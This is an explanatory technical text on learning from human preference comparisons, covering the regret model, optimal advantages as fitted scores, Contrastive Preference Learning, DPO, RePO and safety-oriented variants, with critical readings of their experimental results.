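The usual procedure fits a score to every action in every state so that the total scores of segments predict people's preferences. Programmers call these scores rewards, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are. Negated segment regret is also a sum over steps, and the term for each step is the optimal advantage. If people judge by regret, the best-fitting scores are therefore optimal advantages.

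In the corridor, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the walker who took two steps towards the goal over the one who took two steps away. To match this, the fitted score for a step towards the goal has to be 2 higher than for a step away, although the true reward for both is −1.

A learner can act on these scores in two ways. A greedy learner takes the highest-scoring action in each state. A planning learner treats the scores as rewards and looks for the policy with the highest total reward, as programs that assume partial return normally do.

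As explained earlier, exact advantages used as rewards preserve the best policies, so both learners find them. The best score available in every state is 0, so every state has a value of 0 for the planning learner. Its action values are therefore

Q(s,a) = A*(s,a) + γ × 0 = A*(s,a)

Looking ahead ranks actions in the same order as the scores alone. The discount factor γ also stops mattering, which is convenient because under partial return γ cannot be inferred from comparisons of single steps.

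Planning is unnecessary here, but it is also easy, because reward shaping with V* as the potential produces exact advantages. Knox and colleagues tested the standard learning algorithm Q-learning on 100 simulated grid tasks. It needed less experience to learn with advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences as its rewards than with the true rewards.

### A bias towards or against finishing

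Fitted scores contain errors, and one kind of error is invisible in the data. As the first section showed, comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to every score, so the fit can leave all the scores too high or too low. In the corridor, three different constants give these scores:

| Constant added | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step away and one back |
|---|---|---|---|
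| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The greedy learner walks straight to the goal in all three cases. The planning learner does so in the first two, because every detour lowers its total. In the third, where the constant is 1.5, it gains 1 each time it steps away and back, so it paces forever and never reaches the goal.

Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem in tasks where it is best to continue forever. If every way of continuing loses a little and there is no discounting, the losses eventually exceed any penalty for stopping, so the planning learner ends the task.

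Knox and colleagues therefore proposed looking at loops, segments that start and end in the same state. The planning learner will never finish if the highest total score around any loop is positive, and will finish whenever possible if that score is negative. The bias does no harm if it agrees with the best policy.

They tested this prediction in 1,080 runs, which combined 90 tiny grid tasks with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, segments of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise. The two learners did equally well in 1,005 runs. The loop totals correctly predicted the better learner in 73 of the other 75, and both learners were close to the best policy in the remaining two.

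The bias made a difference in only 7% of these runs, but no grid had more than ten cells, so the figure may not apply to larger tasks. The paper also doesn't establish what makes the loop totals positive or negative in a particular fit. In a small grid, a designer can calculate the totals after fitting, but can't easily predict them.

The partial remedy described earlier, which adds segments that end early and scores every later step 0, also helps if people judge by regret. Suppose one walker steps from cell 1 into the goal and then rests for a step, while another takes two steps towards the goal from cell 50. Neither makes a mistake, so people will choose each equally often. If the fitted scores are too high by a constant c, the first segment totals c and the second 2c. These totals are equal only if c is 0, so the comparison fixes the constant.

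In 30 larger grids, such segments moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but not all the way. The planning learner did poorly without them, but including them made no noticeable difference to the greedy learner.

The designer could instead subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. In 90 small tasks, the two learners then performed identically. Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction because the scores may be rewards if people judge by partial return. Subtracting a different amount in each state could then change which policy is best.

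Their analysis plausibly explains why the usual method works despite its poor model of people. It adds no evidence for the regret model, since that model generated all the preferences in these tests.

### What a language model's score might mean

The best-known use of human comparisons is in training language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method as three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score highly on the reward model without moving too far from a reference version.

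Knox and colleagues describe a conversation as a sequential decision problem. The state is the conversation so far. The model's whole reply is a single action, even though the model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user's next message then helps determine the next state. A person who compares two replies to the same message is comparing two one-step segments with the same starting state.

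The developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 interpreted the fitted score as a reward, but they trained each model to maximise the score of one reply at a time, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is a strange way to use a reward in a conversation with many turns, because rewards are supposed to add up over the whole task. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, the same program makes sense. An advantage already includes the later consequences of a reply, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct at every turn.

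The interpretations also agree if the conversation ends after one reply, because the advantage of a reply is then its reward minus the value of the prompt, and that value cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Over several turns, the interpretations can disagree. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan without giving a budget. The assistant can guess the budget, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the conversation, or ask about it, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a plan with a reward of 5.

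| | Reward now | Reward later | Optimal advantage | People who prefer it, judging by partial return | People who prefer it, judging by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 | 0 | −3 | 88% | 5% |
| Ask | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12% | 95% |

A model trained one reply at a time will learn from the first group of people to guess and from the second to ask. Whether this training is short-sighted therefore depends on whether the people comparing replies look ahead. Knox and colleagues did not test their interpretation with experiments on language models, so how far ahead those people look remains an open question.

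Even if the scores are advantages, they may not suit a different kind of conversation. If users stopped answering questions, asking about the budget would no longer lead to a better plan, so the advantages would change even though the rewards stayed the same. A developer who wants to train for the new conversations therefore needs the rewards. Knox and colleagues say that recovering them with the regret model is a research challenge for tasks this complex.

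### From preferences straight to a policy

A greedy learner doesn't need to know the rewards. It does need scores that are valid advantages, and it must find the highest-scoring action in each state, which is difficult when a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by fitting a policy instead of scores. Their derivation, leaving out discounting, goes as follows:

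1. Start with the regret model, in which the log odds of preferring one segment to another are the difference between their summed optimal advantages.
2. Assume that the ideal policy π* is the best one for someone who values both reward and a certain amount of randomness. The soft advantage of an action is then τ log π*(a|s), as shown earlier.
3. Replace every advantage in the regret model with this expression:

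P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ Σ log π(a|s) in σ₂ − τ Σ log π(a|s) in σ₁))

4. Adjust the policy π to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

The method produces a policy without fitting a reward function, estimating values or planning. It is called contrastive because it raises the probability of actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones.

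In the corridor, a step towards the goal must again score 2 more than a step away. With a noise level of 1, this makes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable, so the fitted policy steps towards the goal 88% of the time.

The fit leaves no constant undetermined here, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding 2 to every log-probability would multiply their sum by 7.4. Hejna and colleagues prove that learning from unlimited preferences generated by their model yields the ideal policy. They also prove that, with any amount of data, the fitted log-probabilities are valid soft advantages for some reward function.

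The second step of the derivation changes the meaning of regret, because even a best action has a negative soft advantage when other actions are also good. The soft advantage was −2.3 for the earlier driver at a junction with ten equally good roads, but it would be 0 for a driver on a road with no turnings. Neither driver makes a mistake, so the original regret model predicts an even split between clips of the two, while the soft version predicts that 91% of people will prefer the clip with no turnings. People seem unlikely to judge this way, although the error may do little harm in training if most comparisons involve clear mistakes.

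### Too little data

With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions in a single state, where people have compared only the first two and chosen each equally often. A policy that takes each of those two actions 50% of the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that takes each of them 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time.

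They solve this by multiplying the total for the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and a noise level of 1, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so the fit now favours actions that appear in the data. They also begin by training the policy to imitate all the recorded behaviour.

The multiplier λ is meant to improve training and doesn't describe how people choose. When λ is below 1, the formula no longer gives a probability of 50% for two identical segments.

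### Early results with robots

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. A program that had learned to succeed every time then estimated each segment's regret, and these estimates determined the preferences.

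The main baseline for the contrastive method was Preference-based Implicit Q-Learning (P-IQL). P-IQL fits scores as if people judged by partial return and then treats them as rewards, so it is a planning learner of the kind that Knox and colleagues analysed. With 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments, the contrastive method did best on five of the six tasks. When the robot worked from camera images, the two methods performed about equally well with this dataset. The contrastive method trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

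The method did better still with a complete ranking of 2,500 segments, but that ranking contains more than three million pairs, far more than people could realistically compare. Since the preferences came from calculated regret, these tests measured how well the method learns when its assumption is roughly true.

A smaller test used real human preferences about two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict people's answers and used it to label many more pairs. They also compared the method with Preference Transformer, whose weighted scores appeared earlier. Higher scores are better.

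| Dataset | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, partly expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, mixed behaviour | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, partly expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, mixed behaviour | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The results are mixed. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the score in the second row is poor because one person labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. That is possible, but the same kind of reasoning could explain away any failure. The three methods differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these scores which preference model is right.

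### Direct Preference Optimization as a special case

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its score for a reply is

τ log [π(reply | prompt) / π₀(reply | prompt)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of one reply from 1% to 2% and lowers that of another from 1% to 0.5%. With τ = 1, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69, so the formula predicts that 80% of people will prefer the first reply. Real replies are far less probable than this, but only the ratios matter.

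Hejna and colleagues show that their method reduces to DPO when both segments are single replies to the same prompt, the task ends after that reply, and the ideal policy stays close to a reference model instead of being as random as possible. Reward and regret make identical predictions in this case, as explained above, so DPO's success with single replies can't show whether people judge by reward or regret.

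Adding up the same log ratios over several turns gives a version of DPO for whole conversations. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-turn human preferences to test it on.

### Labelling clips by who made them

The contrastive method scores every clip as if perfect behaviour would follow each action. Cho and colleagues argue that this causes errors when the clips come from policies of different quality. Suppose a skilled driver gets home fastest by the motorway, while a nervous driver does better on back roads. Preferences will favour the motorway between clips of the skilled driver and the back roads between clips of the nervous one. A learner that treats both as perfect drivers has to explain this contradiction differently, and may attribute it to random traffic.

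Their method therefore labels each clip with the policy that produced it. As mentioned earlier, they define regret as V*(s) minus the action's value under that policy. They prove that this can be written without any rewards:

−regret = τ [log π*(a|s) − D]

The first term is the score from the contrastive method. The second, D, measures how much the policy in the clip, π, is expected to differ from the ideal policy, π*, afterwards. It is the discounted sum of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences at later states, where each divergence is the average of log(π/π*) over the actions π takes in that state. The dizzy walker in the earlier example took a correct step but had a regret of 4, all of it from the mistakes that would follow.

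In practice, the method uses the rest of the clip as its only sample of the future. When the policy that produced a clip is unknown, the method assumes one that always does what the clip shows. This substitute worked nearly as well as the actual policy when all the clips came from similar policies, but clearly worse when their quality varied.

Cho and colleagues repeated the robot-arm tests with four datasets for each of the six tasks, again with preferences based on estimated regret. Their method had a higher average success rate than the contrastive method in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and a higher rate than P-IQL in 14. P-IQL had the higher rate in the other ten, so Cho and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms the others is too strong.

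The contrastive method performed worse than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations, although it had usually outperformed P-IQL in its inventors' tests. Cho and colleagues estimated regret by a simpler procedure and warn that their labels may be noisier. The method's earlier success may therefore have depended on unusually accurate labels. The strong results for P-IQL also support Knox and colleagues' argument that a learner can do well even when it wrongly treats advantage as reward.

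No people took part, so the gains show only that policy labels help on preferences of this kind. A viewer would have to know how the robot usually behaves to judge by this definition of regret, and a short clip may not show that. The model is closer to SP3O, in which people extrapolate the agent's current behaviour, than to the original regret model.

### Regret in language-model training

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to written reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. In their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), each action is a piece of a solution. The regret of a piece is the best value available before it, minus the piece's value if the model that wrote it also writes the rest.

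RePO's score combines DPO's log ratio between the model in training and the reference model with a penalty. The penalty is larger the further the original writer is expected to depart from the ideal policy in the rest of the solution. A promising first line therefore scores lower if its writer would probably make a mistake later.

Policy labels were originally meant to keep a learner from confusing a bad policy with bad luck. That confusion can't arise here, because chance plays no part in what the text contains after a model adds a sentence to a solution. Kim and colleagues instead cite psychology research showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare them with alternatives, and they argue that people judge unfinished reasoning in the same way. They did not test this claim on people comparing solutions.

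They trained two small open models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general conversation, they used about 16,000 preference pairs from a synthetic dataset. For mathematics, they generated eight solutions to each problem and treated every correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one, which gave about 69,000 pairs. The table shows either the percentage of comparisons won against other models' replies or the percentage of problems solved.

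| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation, adjusted for length) | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
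| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is based on prospect theory, did about as well as RePO, and better on all five mathematics tests with the larger model. Two quite different accounts of human judgement led to similar results, so good results can't establish that either account is correct.

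The mathematics results are even less informative about people, because the "preferences" were only labels for which answers were correct. RePO's improvement over DPO on these problems must come from some property of the training objective.

Kim and colleagues propose one such property. They took correct solutions, cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens, and added as many as 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. On GSM8K, this raised the smaller model's score under DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, while its score under RePO barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse, as people tend to, and that DPO has to learn this from examples. However, their main results give DPO a score of 77.3% without any added pairs, and compared with that score the improvement is only 0.4 percentage points.

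### Variants for safety

Two other papers from 2026 use the contrastive method as one component of a safer learner. Both use the soft form of regret in its original sense, the shortfall from optimal behaviour.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider people who want different things but agree on what is dangerous. They prove that everyone will rank every safe run above every unsafe one if the shared penalty for danger is large enough. For example, if a run has ten steps and each person's own reward per step lies between −1 and 1, two runs can differ by at most 20 in those rewards, so with a penalty above 20 everyone ranks the safe run higher.

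A single reward function fitted to such a crowd penalizes danger, but it also reflects the goals of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the preferences and train a second policy to combine them for a new task. Because the skills can come from either the contrastive method or an ordinary reward model, the approach doesn't depend on people judging by regret, and its success is not evidence that they do.

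Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask people which of two segments does the task better and whether each segment is safe. Their program, PreSa, fits the contrastive formula to the preferences while requiring the policy to make safe segments more probable than a reference level and unsafe ones less probable. The weight on this requirement rises during training whenever the policy does not meet it.

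In the simulated tests, Gong and colleagues generated the preferences from summed reward, although their formula assumes regret. They argue that advantages are a reshaped version of the rewards and lead to the same policy. The best policy is indeed the same, but rewards and advantages can still rank short segments differently, especially when the segments start in different places. PreSa nevertheless kept to the safety limit on most tasks, so its formula can evidently be useful even when another preference model generated the labels.

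They also collected human feedback on simulated driving at an intersection and in a U-turn. PreSa drove safely in 85% of test runs, compared with 77% for the plain contrastive method, which was trained on people's overall preferences, and 63% for a method that learns separate models of reward and danger. PreSa and the plain contrastive method use the same regret-based score, so the difference between their results is evidence for asking about safety separately. It is not evidence about whether the people who gave the feedback were judging by regret.
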